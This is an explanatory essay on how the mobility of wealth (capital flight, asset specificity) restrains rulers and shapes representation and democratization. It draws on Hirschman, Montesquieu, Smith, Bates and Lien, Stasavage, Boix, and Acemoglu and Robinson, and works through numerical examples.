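# Capital flight and mobile wealth as a restraint on governments

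## What is capital flight, and why would a government fear it?

Capital flight occurs when owners move their wealth out of a country because they fear taxation, seizure, inflation or disorder there. For example, a family might wire its savings to a foreign bank before an election, or a company might sell its shops and invest the proceeds abroad. The government loses the tax it would have collected on that wealth, and other people in the country lose the jobs and loans it financed. The social scientists Robert Bates, Carles Boix, Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson have argued that the fear of such losses has restrained rulers, won owners a voice in government and made the rich more willing to accept democracy. Other writers think the same fear limits what elected governments can do. Both arguments rely on a few ideas about what it means to move wealth out of a country, some of which date from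 the eighteenth century.

### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman asked what people do when a firm or organisation they depend on gets worse. They can leave, as when a customer switches to a competitor or a member resigns, which he called exit. Or they can stay and push for change from within, which he called voice. First Things' *Exit and Voice* quotes him describing voice as ranging "from faint grumbling to violent protest". He thought economists had studied exit and neglected voice, while political scientists had done the reverse.

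People can use both exit and voice. An owner who can leave may get a better hearing when he complains, and much of the literature on mobile wealth is about that combination. Hirschman later recalled that he had at first treated exit as generally costless and voice as the expensive option. That is about right for someone switching brands of soap, but whether it holds for someone with a fortune depends on what the fortune consists of.

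Hirschman turned to governments in *Exit, Voice, and the State* (1978), where he discussed the departure of both people and capital. Writers have since used "exit" for at least four different acts, which hurt a government in different ways.

An owner can move an asset out of the country, by sailing a ship to another port or crating up machinery. Hirschman gives the example of a transnational company that moves a subsidiary out of a country it considers unsafe. An owner can also move abroad and leave the asset behind. The philosopher David Hume complained that holders of England's public debt could live anywhere and still draw their interest. The government then loses any tax that depends on where the owner lives, but the asset stays within its reach.

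Legal title or money can cross the border while the owner and the physical asset stay put. For example, a landlord can put a building in the name of a foreign company, or a saver can sell local bonds and buy foreign ones. Hirschman thought the main threat of this kind came from a country's own richer citizens, because they could send money abroad on a massive scale whenever events at home alarmed them.

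The last form is declining to reinvest, which is easy to miss because nothing has to cross a border. A mill keeps running, but its owner doesn't replace the looms. Foreign banks do something similar when they refuse to "roll over" a country's loans (lend again as old ones fall due). Declining to reinvest is slow, but it is possible even for a mine owner, who has no other way to withdraw.

### How much value survives the move

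Asset specificity, written σ, is economists' term for the share of an asset's value that the owner loses by moving it abroad. An asset worth V at home is worth (1 − σ)V abroad.

A field has a σ of 1, or very close to 1. Its owner can move abroad and live on the rent, but the government can still tax that rent where it arises. Selling the field first helps only if the buyer doesn't expect a heavy land tax, because a buyer who does will offer a correspondingly lower price. A bank balance has a σ near 0, because the owner can move all of it abroad except what is lost to a fee and perhaps a poor exchange rate.

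A factory is partly mobile. Suppose one is worth 10 million as a going concern, and its machines would fetch 3 million abroad after the costs of dismantling and freight. The building, the trained workforce and the local customers would stay behind. An owner who moved would keep 30 per cent of the value, so σ, the share lost by moving, is 0.7.

The share of an asset's value lost in moving it abroad, σ, limits how much a government can take before the owner does better to leave. If no other country taxed at all, the factory's owner would stay as long as the government left more than 3 million of the 10. The depositor would leave once a levy cost more than the transfer fee, while the farmer would stay under almost any tax. If the other country takes a share t, the owner stays as long as the share taken at home is below σ + t(1 − σ), so a foreign tax of 20 per cent raises the factory's ceiling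 from 70 to 76 per cent. Boix built his account of democratization around σ. A new way of sending money can lower σ for a whole class of owners.

### Taxing, taking and promising

There is no sharp line between taxation and expropriation. A tax follows a general rule that owners know in advance, and it leaves them a reason to stay in business. Expropriation takes property without full payment, either all at once or through taxes and rules that leave the owner little.

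The rate alone does not separate taxation from confiscation. Sir James Steuart, in *An Inquiry into the Principles of Political Economy* (1767), held that even very high charges would not ruin industrious people if the charges were proportional, general, permanent and slow to rise. A charge ruined them when it came suddenly, fell unequally on people in the same condition and kept changing its target. A low rate can also come close to confiscation. Adam Smith, in Book V of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), described a tax of 2 per cent that Holland once levied on everything each citizen owned. Dutch capital seldom earned more than 3 per cent, so the tax took about two-thirds of a year's income from it. Smith wrote that the Dutch paid out of affection for a government they had just set up by insurrection. He thought the same charge every year would have ruined them.

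A ruler who can seize wealth has trouble convincing its owners that he won't. Before merchants arrive, he has every reason to offer them low taxes. Once their goods are in his port, he no longer needs to attract them and can seize the goods. Owners can foresee this, so they stay away or hide what they have, and the ruler ends up poorer than if he had been able to bind himself. He lacks a credible commitment, which is a promise that others believe because the person who made it can't break it or would suffer for doing so.

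A hypothetical example shows how the ability to leave can restrain a ruler. Suppose merchants hold goods worth 100, and a ruler who has promised not to seize them can collect 3 a year in tax. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, that stream of tax is worth 60 today (3 divided by 0.05). Seizing everything brings in 100, so if no court can stop him, he breaks his promise. But if the merchants can get 80 of the 100 out before he can seize it, seizure brings in only 20. The tax is now worth three times as much, so he keeps his promise. The merchants can do the same calculation, so they believe him. Their ability to leave therefore benefits the ruler, because it brings him trade he could not otherwise have attracted.

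The result holds only if the merchants are faster than the soldiers and the ruler cares about later years. If he is losing a war and discounts the future at 20 per cent, the stream of tax is worth only 15 to him, so he takes the 20.

### Montesquieu, Steuart and Smith

People noticed that money was easy to move long before anyone thought this might have political benefits. Hirschman quotes James Harrington, the seventeenth-century English theorist who tied forms of government to the distribution of land. Harrington compared land to a hooded falcon tied to its perch, and money to the falcon with the least hold and the swiftest flight. He saw money's mobility as a reason to leave it out of his theory.

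A century later, Montesquieu was more hopeful in *The Spirit of Laws* (1748). He divided wealth into land, which belongs to a particular state, and "movable effects" such as money, company stock, ships and bills of exchange, which belong to the whole world. A bill of exchange was a written order to pay that let a merchant hand over silver in one city and have an agent pay out the same sum in another, without transporting coins.

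Montesquieu argues for the political importance of the bill of exchange in book 21 of *The Spirit of the Laws*, starting with how medieval kings robbed Jews. King John of England imprisoned Jews to get their wealth. One man had a tooth pulled each day for seven days, and on the eighth he paid ten thousand marks of silver. Henry III extorted fourteen thousand marks from Aaron of York, and another ten thousand for the queen. The Jews then invented the bill of exchange, in his account, and the richest merchant came to own only "invisible effects", which he could send anywhere unnoticed. From then on, Montesquieu says, princes had to govern more prudently than they would have chosen to, because sudden seizures no longer worked. The philosopher Céline Spector points out that self-interest is enough to restrain rulers here, without help from reason or virtue.

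Montesquieu's story is weak as history. Historians no longer credit Jewish refugees with inventing the bill of exchange and trace it to Italian merchants, though his argument does not depend on who invented it. A more serious problem is that he names no prince who held back for fear that wealth would leave. His own example of King John, who got at hidden money by seizing its owner, also suggests that movable wealth does little to protect an owner who cannot leave.

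Later writers often shorten Steuart's claim, which covered more than capital flight. He called the modern economy the "most effectual bridle" ever invented against despotism, and by this he meant the whole system of trade, credit and regular taxes. He compared the old kind of authority to a wedge, which a man can use on wood or stone and throw aside, and authority in a state that lives off industry to a watch, which breaks unless handled very gently. He thought this restrained even absolute monarchs, whatever their constitutions allowed them. The restraint did not make a state weak, in his view, because a modern state with limited powers could draw on its people's wealth far more effectively than any despot. He even praised rulers who set up such an economy as a check on their successors, which comes close to the modern idea of credible commitment. For evidence, he left readers to find their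 own examples among the princes of the day.

Steuart also saw that the burden falls on landowners when money gets away. He wrote that a statesman who cannot lay hold of private wealth "turns his views upon solid property", and that the landlords come to resent both him and the moneyed people who can evade him. On this account, the restraint protects people who can leave and may make things worse for everyone else.

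Smith was writing about taxation by governments in general, and his cases included Hamburg, the Swiss cantons, Holland and England. He gave two reasons why a state should not tax the interest on capital (which he called "stock") as readily as the rent of land. First, anyone can see how much land a man has, but the size of his capital is nearly always a secret, and no people would tolerate the constant inquisition needed to discover it. Second, land cannot move, while the owner of stock is "properly a citizen of the world" and will take it elsewhere if a country becomes burdensome. Because capital is used to cultivate land and employ labour, rents and wages fall along with profits when it leaves, so the people who stay bear part of the cost.

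Smith's evidence is better than that of the other two because he could describe what states did. They avoided close inquiry into people's wealth and kept the tax low. He guessed that English assessors rated most land at less than half its value and most stock at barely a fiftieth. In Hamburg, each inhabitant owed a quarter of one per cent of all he possessed, worked out the sum himself, and paid it on oath without declaring what he was worth. People generally supposed that the citizens paid honestly. Smith's explanation was that Hamburg was a small republic whose people trusted their magistrates and believed that the money would be spent as intended. So a government may still be able to tax wealth that it can neither observe nor keep in the country, if the owners agree with what it is doing. Bates and Donald Lien later formally modelled a version of this idea.

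### When the threat works

The threat of capital flight does not restrain a government that does not want the wealth. Many authoritarian rulers have been glad to see their opponents leave, and some have deported them. Hirschman suggests that mass emigration from Europe in the nineteenth century suited the governments concerned because it removed many socialists and anarchists. Rulers are less willing to lose capital than opponents, but one who lives on oil revenue may not mind losing a few textile mills.

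The owner has to be able to leave, which requires a low σ and a government that allows exit. A government that values what is leaving can offer better terms, but it can also block the exit. Hirschman compares two cases of emigration. In the late 1950s Ireland was losing about 15 people per thousand each year, and its politicians accepted without opposition a national plan to develop the economy and keep people at home. East Germany had a similar problem and built the Berlin Wall.

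Capital flight also requires another place that is willing to take the wealth and treat it better. Hirschman observed that owners of capital in the largest and most powerful countries may feel that there is "no place else to go". He expected them to use voice instead, by trying to sway public opinion and policy. Owners in small countries near a safe haven have less need to do so.

Finally, the government has to know all this before it acts. Flight that surprises a finance ministry hurts the government but comes too late to restrain it. The secrecy that Montesquieu admired works against the owners here, because a ruler who cannot see how much money is in the country cannot tell how much he could lose. He also has to believe that the money will stay if he restrains himself. If the owners will move it whatever he does, he has good reason to seize what he can first.

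## How can the power to leave win owners a say in government?

A ruler who fears that wealth will leave can tax it less or offer its owners something else they want, such as peace with a trading partner or a seat on the council that approves taxes. In *A Note on Taxation, Development and Representative Government*, Bates and Lien (1985) modeled when a ruler gains from such an offer, with the rise of parliaments in western Europe in mind.

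### What the ruler buys

The ruler in the model wants revenue. When he taxes a group, its tax base (the wealth or income the tax applies to) shrinks, because some owners move what they have, hide it or stop producing it. The merchants' base may shrink faster than the farmers' as the rate rises. Each group has a tax rate above which further increases bring in less money.

The ruler can also use policy to raise revenue, because a group withdraws less of its wealth at any given tax rate when he defers to its wishes. When two groups want opposite policies, he picks the one that adds more to his revenue. The farmers' wishes count for little, since they would pay most of their tax anyway. Bates and Lien concluded that such bargains may become better for citizens as their assets become more mobile.

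A made-up example shows how this can favour a group that pays little tax. Suppose each of two groups has a tax base of 100(1 − e(t − c)), where t is the tax rate, which cannot exceed 1, e is how strongly the group responds to tax, and c is a policy favour, measured as the tax cut that would please the group equally. The ruler's revenue is the rate times the base, and he sets the rate that raises the most.

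| Group | Favour (c) | Best tax rate | Tax base | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile (e = 2) | 0 | 25% | 50 | 12.5 |
| Mobile (e = 2) | 0.1 | 30% | 60 | 18 |
| Fixed (e = 0.5) | 0 | 100% | 50 | 50 |
| Fixed (e = 0.5) | 0.1 | 100% | 55 | 55 |

The favour lets the ruler raise the mobile group's tax rate even as its tax base grows, so he collects 5.5 more from it. The same favour to the fixed group brings in 5 more. If he can favour only one group, he chooses the mobile one, although without favours it pays a quarter as much tax as the fixed group.

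The favour brings in only slightly more from the mobile group than from the fixed one. If the ruler left both tax rates unchanged, it would bring in exactly 5 from either group. As long as the best rate stays below the 100 per cent ceiling, the gain from a favour is 50c + 25ec², so mobility affects only the second term. That term is tiny for small favours but grows quickly as they get larger. With a favour of 0.4, the ruler gains 28 by pleasing the mobile group and 20 by pleasing the fixed one. Group size also matters. If the fixed group's base were 12 per cent larger, a favour of 0.1 would bring in 5.6 from it, and the ruler would side with the fixed group instead.

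Bates and Lien wrote that their analysis gave insight into both the origins and the limitations of political democracy. It explains why a ruler might listen to subjects when no law requires it, because they can withdraw their wealth. He has no such reason to listen to people who own nothing or cannot leave, however many of them there are. Bates and Lien said they were using the tools of conventional economics on themes that Marxist writers had developed most clearly, such as the idea that governments which depend on private wealth tend to serve the people who own it.

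### Why ask for a seat?

A king can do the merchants a favour without giving them a say in government. He can grant them their peace treaty, collect the tax and then go to war. If an assembly has to approve the next tax, his promise of peace is more credible, so the merchants are more willing to pay.

Yet an owner who can leave easily may not bother with assemblies. In *Interstate Competition and Political Stability*, Hugh-Jones (2010) modelled a bad ruler who takes as much as he can without driving assets abroad. Suppose staying is worth 100 to the owners before the ruler takes his share, and moving is worth 40. A bad ruler takes 60, so the owners would gain 60 by replacing him with a good one who takes nothing. If moving becomes easier and its value rises to 80, the bad ruler can take only 20, and the owners would gain only 20 by replacing him. That gives the owners less reason to fight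 for democracy and the ruler less reason to resist it. Hugh-Jones quotes Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's long-serving leader, who imagined himself at 21, not wanting to change life in Singapore and having a house in Perth or Vancouver to fall back on.

Hugh-Jones tested this on countries after the Second World War, using the financial openness of their neighbours as a measure of how easily wealth could leave. Countries with more open neighbours changed their level of democracy less often. He found strong evidence that democracies broke down less often and weaker evidence that dictatorships democratized less often. If he is right, the owners most likely to demand a say in government are those who could leave but would lose a lot by leaving.

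### England and France

England is the usual example of taxpayers winning a parliament. In the late thirteenth century its kings taxed "movables", meaning crops, livestock and household goods, and charged a duty on exported wool. A parliament granted Edward I a duty of 6 shillings and 8 pence a sack in 1275. In 1294 he raised it to 40 shillings because he needed money for war with France. After protests, he gave up the higher duty in 1297 and promised not to take such charges again without common consent.

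This looks like the bargain in the model, but neither tax fell on wealth that owners could easily move abroad to escape it. Farmers would not take their oxen overseas to avoid a tax, but they could hide them, and the king relied on local men to value them, so he needed taxpayers' cooperation. Wool did leave the country, but it went through ports where officials could weigh it. Merchants could also pass much of the duty on by paying growers less, so landowners had good reason to object to the higher duty even though their own wealth was in land, which could not be moved.

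Boucoyannis (2015), in *No Taxation of Elites, No Representation*, argues that parliamentary representation began as a duty imposed by strong kings, not through bargaining at all. The king ordered nobles to attend and penalized those who were absent without his written permission. He ordered towns and counties to send representatives with full power to bind them, a device borrowed from Roman legal practice, so that nobody at home could disown what their representative had agreed to. The communities had to pay for this, and a knight's expenses could be twice the daily wage for military service. Kings summoned the Commons regularly only from the 1290s, and at first the Commons merely assented to what others had settled.

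In a later essay, *Medieval Institutions*, Boucoyannis reports that taxation accounted for at most a third of the English Parliament's meetings before 1350, and for 15 per cent in the two decades before the "Model Parliament" of 1295. She thinks the main business was justice. People at every level of society constantly wanted lawsuits settled, whereas kings asked for taxes only occasionally, so judicial business made Parliament meet regularly and kings used the meetings to seek taxes. English kings could enforce attendance because they had unusual power over their nobles. In her data on 317 nobles between 1200 and 1350, the crown had confiscated the land of at least 44 per cent for breaches of feudal obligation before Parliament emerged.

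France was richer and more populous but had a weaker parliament, the Estates-General. French nobles were largely exempt from tax, and the commoners' chamber, the Third Estate, represented towns but not the countryside. Communities often gave their delegates strict instructions, so a king could not count on the assembly's decisions to bind anyone. After 1614, kings did not call the Estates-General again until 1789.

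Both theories can explain France. By Bates and Lien's reasoning, a crown that lived off peasants had little to gain from pleasing them, because peasants could not take their fields elsewhere. Boucoyannis would reply that the nobles had no reason to support a parliament because the king could not tax them. The French nobles are a difficult case for any argument from mobility, because they held land and still escaped most taxation by using their own power rather than by moving.

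Boucoyannis also points out that parliaments were associated with higher taxes. This alone is largely consistent with the bargaining model, in which the mobile group also pays more once it gets the policies it wants. The timing is harder for the model to explain, because English kings were already extracting two to three times as much as French kings before Parliament took shape. Parliament therefore cannot have made such taxation possible.

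She does accept that bargaining mattered later, once an assembly existed, and the conflicts of the seventeenth century fit that account better. The Stuart kings tried to raise money without Parliament through forced loans, monopolies and new customs duties, and Parliament ended up in control of taxation after a civil war and the revolution of 1688. By the eighteenth century, according to *Political and Institutional Development in England* (Koyama, 2026), England was the only European country with both a highly capable state and strong constraints on its ruler. So mobile wealth probably did not create the English Parliament, though the threat of withholding money helped Parliament gain power over the king.

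### Cities that merchants ran

The argument fits the merchant city-states of Italy, Germany and the Low Countries better, because much of the wealth there was money and goods. In *States of Credit* (2011), the political scientist David Stasavage studied government borrowing in these places. Lending is a good test because a lender can withdraw simply by declining to lend again. Stasavage collected the interest rates that states and cities paid between the thirteenth and eighteenth centuries, and recorded whether each had an assembly and whether it could veto taxes, help administer them and monitor spending.

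City-states began issuing long-term debt as early as the thirteenth century, while larger territorial states began only in the sixteenth. City-states also paid less interest. Stasavage argues that this was because the people who lent to a city also sat on its council, where they could make sure it repaid them. A decade later, in the Oxford Centre for Intellectual History's *Parliamentary Culture and Public Credit*, he added that large states with active parliaments had no better credit on average than large states with weak parliaments or none. Landowners outnumbered merchants in those parliaments, and landowners did not usually lend to the state.

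In *Small States, Big Credit*, Stasavage gave Novak and Slauter (2012) three reasons to doubt that wealth explains why city-states could borrow cheaply. Territorial states had rich cities too. Some city-states went on borrowing cheaply after their economies had stagnated. And when craft guilds or other groups pushed the merchants out of power, the same city found it harder to borrow. The third reason is the most convincing, because the city and its trade stayed where they were while the government changed. But a revolt is also a crisis, and lenders might have demanded more interest whoever was in charge. Stasavage concedes that his coding of some assemblies was closer to educated guesswork, and he had no data on how much each government borrowed.

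Stasavage found that owners of money got favourable treatment where they controlled the council, but his evidence does not show that the power to leave gave them that control. He did not measure how easily they could have moved their money elsewhere. They may have won their seats by threatening to leave, or by being the richest people in town.

De Long and Shleifer (1993), in *Princes and Merchants*, compared the growth of cities with more than 30,000 people under different kinds of ruler. They divided western Europe into nine regions and the years from 1050 to 1800 into five periods. They classed each region in each period as "absolutist" if the prince could bend the law to his will, and as free if estates, merchants or feudal custom limited him. Their comparison allowed for lasting differences between regions and for shocks that hit the whole continent, such as the plague.

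A century of absolutist rule was associated with about 178,000 fewer people in a region's large cities, though the true figure could be between about 80,000 and 280,000. For comparison, all the large cities of western Europe held 4.7 million people in 1650. Leaving out England cuts the estimate by almost 30 per cent. A second set of population figures, covering 14 regions, gave a loss of about 149,000. Excluding royal capitals, which could grow by taxing the countryside, reduced that loss to 89,000.

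Six regions switched between absolutist and non-absolutist rule, and in five of them the large cities grew faster without an absolutist prince. The exception was France, where city growth sped up under the Bourbon kings. De Long and Shleifer considered whether prosperous cities might have been better at resisting princes, which would reverse cause and effect. They answered with cases in which conquest came first, such as southern Italy, which was the richer half of the peninsula when a Norman dynasty took it in the eleventh century but was far poorer than the north by 1500.

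Antwerp is their clearest case of exit. Between 1570 and 1620 a substantial part of its population fled to Amsterdam to escape Spanish taxes and the Inquisition. Amsterdam gained people and trade at Spain's expense, but the people who stayed in Antwerp did not get a freer government. The authors admit that they cannot tell from their figures how common such flight was. Absolutism might have driven merchants and craftsmen to neighbouring regions or back to the countryside.

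De Long and Shleifer argue that princes kept ruling this way, despite losing so much by it, because they had short horizons. Of the 31 English rulers on their list, 18 had serious trouble with the succession, and a monarch had only a 22 per cent chance of passing the throne peacefully to an heir two generations on. The threat of flight restrains only a ruler who cares about later years, and many of these kings had little reason to care about them.

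Historians of Florence found that cities like it taxed much more heavily than feudal states did, as Marginal Revolution's *European City-States and Economic Growth* (2012) points out. This contradicts De Long and Shleifer's inference that free governments taxed less. Bates and Lien would expect high taxes where taxpayers control them, but such taxes are hard to reconcile with the idea that owners used their power mainly to keep taxes down.

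### War, distance and custom

War also pushed European rulers towards assemblies, because it made kings desperate for cash, and the threat to withhold money carried more weight when an army was waiting for its pay. But rulers all over Europe and Asia fought wars, and most of them had councils of nobles. Cox, Dincecco and Onorato (2023) note in *Window of Opportunity* that only European monarchs expanded those councils into parliaments, so war cannot be the whole explanation. In a related paper, Cox and colleagues treat town rights as goods in a market. The king had a price for self-government or a seat in his council, and merchants decided what to bid. Trade gave some towns the money to pay, so mobile wealth is part of the explanation alongside war.

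The sociologist Charles Tilly, in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), explained why the same need for money produced different governments. Rulers had to share power with merchants where merchants held much of the wealth, because they needed their cooperation to raise money from it. Where there was little wealth besides land, rulers allied with the landlords and taxed the peasants heavily. Russia's rulers did this and built a powerful state without giving most taxpayers any say.

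Stasavage puts more weight on distance. An assembly has to meet often to monitor government spending, and in the Middle Ages members could do that only if they lived within a reasonable journey of one another. He found that compact states were much more likely to have active assemblies. The effect of distance is hard to separate from the threat of exit, because a merchant in a small state like Florence was also closer to the border than one in the middle of France. De Long and Shleifer noted that some feudal domains were so small that merchants could flee from one to the next, which restrained petty lords. Even so, they found some evidence that big cities grew more slowly under feudal anarchy than under absolutism, perhaps because the next domain was often no safer.

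Europeans also had habits of consent that arose independently of mobile capital. Feudal lords expected a king to ask before he took more than custom allowed. When Edward I summoned the clergy in 1295, he cited a maxim from Roman law that what touches all should be approved by all. He may not have been very sincere, but these traditions gave a king who needed money an established way to ask for it and gave his subjects an argument for refusing.

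The political scientist Michael Ross tested the general link between tax and representation in *Does Taxation Lead to Representation?* (2004), using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He found evidence that governments become more democratic when taxes rise relative to the services people get in return, but found none that they do so when they take a larger share of people's income. People seem to demand a say when they are getting poor value, which could happen whether or not they can leave.

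In *Tax and the Governance Dividend*, Moore (2023) says the broad claim that taxation makes governments more responsive is probably right over the long run of history, but he warns that governments can use their control over tax collection to divide citizens. The ruler Bates and Lien describe has good reason to do so, since conceding something to a few mobile taxpayers may mean giving up less than conceding it to everybody.

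### Who had a seat

The owners who gained a say in these governments did not always hold mobile wealth. Silve claims in *Democratic spillovers* that democratization happened only where representative bodies served the owners of the more mobile asset. Medieval England fits this claim poorly, because from 1430 a man needed freehold land worth 40 shillings a year to vote for a county's members of Parliament, so the county vote went to the owners of fixed wealth. Merchants were represented through the towns but remained a minority in Parliament even in the eighteenth century. Stasavage thinks they secured cheap public credit by allying with landowners in the Whig Party. By the middle of the century Britain could borrow at rates as low as 3 per cent, as the merchant-run Dutch Republic had done long before.

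The city-states came closer to government by mobile wealth, and most of their inhabitants did not benefit. The councils taxed ordinary consumption goods to pay interest to lenders, many of whom were council members. When the guilds took power, they were often reluctant to keep paying such taxes for the lenders' benefit, and the lenders became more reluctant to lend. The merchants' votes and money had done nothing to extend the vote to the majority, and wealthy creditors who watched a guild revolt had good reason to fear what the majority would do with it.

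## Why might mobile wealth make the rich less afraid of democracy?

The rich lenders of a medieval city had reason to fear a government of craftsmen, and the rich in the nineteenth century had a similar reason to fear universal suffrage. Most of the new voters would be poor, and they could vote to tax the rich and share out the proceeds. Boix argued in *Democracy and Redistribution* (2003) that the strength of this fear depends on how unequal a country is and how easily the rich can move their wealth. If a heavy tax would drive wealth abroad, poor voters have a selfish reason to keep the tax low, so the rich lose less by letting them vote.

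Bates and Lien imagine a ruler who offers owners a say because he wants their money. In Boix's account, the owners already control the government and are deciding whether to share that control with everyone else.

### Boix's model

Each person owns some capital, k, and the average person owns 1. Capital brings its owner an income of k at home and k(1 − σ) abroad, where σ is asset specificity, the share of value lost in the move. A democratic government taxes all income at a single rate, t, and pays everyone an equal share of the proceeds. Taxation also wastes some income, for instance because people work less or spend effort on avoiding it. If the waste is t²/2 per person, someone with capital k ends up with

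k(1 − t) + t − t²/2.

The median voter, the one in the middle of the range of opinion, chooses the tax. In an unequal country, this voter's capital, k_p, is below the average. When the tax rises by one percentage point, the voter pays 0.01k_p more and receives 0.01(1 − t) more. The voter therefore wants the tax to rise until 1 − t equals k_p, which gives a rate of 1 − k_p. The poorer the median voter is relative to the average, the higher the tax.

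Exit puts a ceiling on this. Owners do better to move their capital abroad once t is higher than σ. Voters don't want that to happen, because the rich pay most of the tax and the poor would be left taxing one another. The tax is therefore either 1 − k_p or σ, whichever is lower. (Taxes abroad would raise the ceiling, but the basic model leaves them out.)

The rich then decide whether to allow democracy. They can keep the majority out by force, which costs each of them ρ in soldiers' pay, damage and lost business. A rich person with capital k_w compares k_w − ρ with his income under the democratic tax.

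Suppose nine-tenths of the people each have capital of 0.4 and the other tenth each have 6.4, so the average is 1. Repression costs each rich person 2.

| | Tax rate | Rich person's income | Poor person's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repression | 0% | 4.40 | 0.40 |
| Democracy, fixed wealth (σ = 1) | 60% | 2.98 | 0.58 |
| Democracy, mobile wealth (σ = 0.2) | 20% | 5.30 | 0.50 |

When wealth is fixed, the rich would get 2.98 in a democracy and 4.40 by repression, so they repress. When σ is 0.2, voters can't tax above 20 per cent without driving capital away. The rich would then get 5.30 in a democracy, so they accept it, and the poor get 0.50. The poor would do best in a democracy with fixed wealth, but the rich would repress them instead, leaving them with 0.40.

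The rich come to accept democracy when σ falls to about 0.36. At that tax rate, democracy costs each of them exactly 2, and a poor person's income is about 0.55, the most that the rich will tolerate. Further mobility only hurts the poor. Their income falls to 0.43 at a σ of 0.05, and it is back to 0.40 at a σ of 0, where they can vote but can't tax anyone. Differences in σ above 0.6 have no effect, because these voters don't want to tax above 60 per cent anyway. An owner whose factory would lose 70 per cent of its value in a move therefore gets no protection from being able to move it.

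The result also depends on how much repression costs. With fixed wealth, the rich accept democracy only if repression would cost each of them more than 3.42. With a σ of 0.2, that threshold falls to 1.10. Mobile wealth makes democracy acceptable in more cases, but a regime with a cheap and loyal army may still prefer to keep the majority out of power.

Mobile wealth reassures the rich because a majority otherwise has trouble committing itself to low taxes. Suppose wealth cannot be moved, and the leaders of the poor promise never to tax above 20 per cent if the poor get the vote. Once the poor can vote, breaking the promise would raise their incomes from 0.50 to 0.58, so the rich have no reason to believe it. If wealth is mobile, breaking the promise would leave the poor worse off, so the rich can believe it. The merchants' ability to leave made a ruler's promise credible in the same way.

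But a majority that controls the government could forbid people to send money abroad, and if the ban worked, it could tax at 60 per cent again. The rich therefore have to believe that they will still be able to move their money abroad after they give up power. The model takes σ as given, which is reasonable for someone who already keeps his money in a foreign bank, but less so for someone who plans to move it when the need arises.

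### Why would the rich extend the vote?

In Boix's model, keeping the majority out of power takes resources, but the model doesn't explain why doing so sometimes becomes harder. Acemoglu and Robinson, in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), argue that elites extend the vote when they face a threat of revolution. They read Bates and Lien as arguing that democracy was a by-product of rulers' need for revenue, and they don't think the evidence supports this.

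Their theory starts with the question of why poor people would bother with elections. If they can force the elite to give them the vote, they should also be able to force it to give them money.

Acemoglu and Robinson argue that de facto power, the ability to get one's way by force or disruption, rarely lasts. A depression or a lost war may bring crowds onto the streets and leave the army unable to clear them, but a year later the crowds have gone home. They contrast this with de jure power, which comes from institutions such as an electoral law and tends to last longer. People who have de facto power today can use it to obtain de jure power for later.

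The book's second chapter, *Our Argument*, quotes J. R. Stephens, a member of the Chartist movement, which campaigned for British workers to have the vote. In 1839 Stephens called universal suffrage "a knife and fork question" and said it meant a good coat, hat, roof and dinner for every working man. Workers could have demanded these things directly, but the elite might have stopped providing them once the danger was over. With the vote, workers could hope to keep getting them.

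The elite would rather make a temporary concession than give up power, but everyone knows it can withdraw the concession later. If the citizens don't believe its promises, it must either use force or give them the power to set policy themselves. Democracy is a credible commitment because the people who benefit from future taxes also decide on them.

The numbers from the table illustrate this. Suppose wealth is fixed and a revolution would destroy 55 per cent of all income. The poor would divide the rest, getting 0.50 each, and the rich would have nothing. The rich promise to tax themselves at 60 per cent without holding elections. A poor person gets 0.58 if they keep the promise and 0.40 if they break it. If both are equally likely, the promise is worth 0.49, so the poor revolt. A democracy would give them 0.58 for certain, so they accept it. The rich offer democracy only if repression is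 expensive enough. If it cost 2, they would still repress, but if it cost 4, they would be left with 2.40, so they would prefer the 2.98 they get under democracy.

Oddly, this implies that the poor may be less likely to get the vote if they always pose a threat of revolt. An elite that faced a credible threat every year would have to keep its promises every year, so citizens could rely on those promises without elections. In *A Theory of Political Transitions*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) had earlier modelled the threat as one that comes and goes with recessions. When incomes are low, people lose less by stopping work to revolt. The rich also lose less by staging a coup, so recessions endanger democracies as well as dictatorships.

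Elites often said that they were giving way to avoid something worse. Earl Grey, the prime minister behind Britain's First Reform Act of 1832, told Parliament when he proposed it in 1831 that his principle was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Crowds surrounded the Swedish parliament during its vote on reform in 1866, and a broad suffrage movement and a strike preceded the reform of 1909. However, Grey firmly opposed universal suffrage. His reform gave the vote to the middle classes but not to most workers, so it looks more like a concession to reduce a threat than a commitment to what the poor majority wanted.

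Some scholars put more weight on conflicts within the elite. On one account, the British politicians Disraeli and Gladstone extended the vote in 1867 because each wanted new supporters for his party. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that such splits usually begin with pressure from people outside the elite. But pressure alone can't explain the outcome, since the authorities in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968 answered demands for democracy with force. Whether an elite represses or gives way depends on how much it would lose from each, and inequality and the form of its wealth affect those losses.

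### Does equality help?

Boix agrees with Acemoglu and Robinson that great inequality makes the rich more afraid of democracy. Suppose each poor person in the example has 0.2 and each rich person has 8.2. Voters would then want a tax of 80 per cent, and the rich would accept democracy only if σ were below about 0.27, down from 0.36. Wealth therefore has to be more mobile in a more unequal country to reassure the rich.

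They disagree about countries that are already fairly equal. If the poor have 0.8 each and the rich have 2.8, the voters want a tax of only 20 per cent, which would cost each rich person 0.38. In Boix's model the rich then choose democracy whether or not their wealth is mobile, because repression costs 2. The chapter *Empirical Evidence* in his book summarizes the general claim that low inequality weakens the demand for redistribution, which makes democracy's taxes bearable to the richest people.

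In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, the same country may never become democratic. The poor already have 0.80 and would get only 0.50 from a revolution, so they don't threaten one, and the rich have no reason to give anything up. More generally, the poor gain from a revolution only if the elite's share of income is larger than the share the revolution would destroy. The elite's share was 64 per cent in the original example but is only 28 per cent here.

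Boix expects democracy to become more likely as a country becomes more equal, while Acemoglu and Robinson expect it to be most likely when inequality is moderate. Acemoglu and Robinson place Singapore at the equal end (where people are content enough to leave the regime alone), Britain in the middle, and apartheid South Africa at the unequal end. Argentina had effective male suffrage from 1912, but it was unequal enough that its elite kept overthrowing democracy, with coups in 1930, 1955 and 1976.

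These placements are hard to check because *Our Argument* defines inequality as the gap between the ruling group and the rest of the population, which it warns may not match standard income statistics. A country ruled by soldiers or an ethnic minority could look equal on one measure and unequal on the other. The disagreement also comes partly from an assumption about ρ. In Boix's model, the rich have to pay to keep even a fairly contented majority out of power, while in Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, excluding a contented majority costs them nothing.

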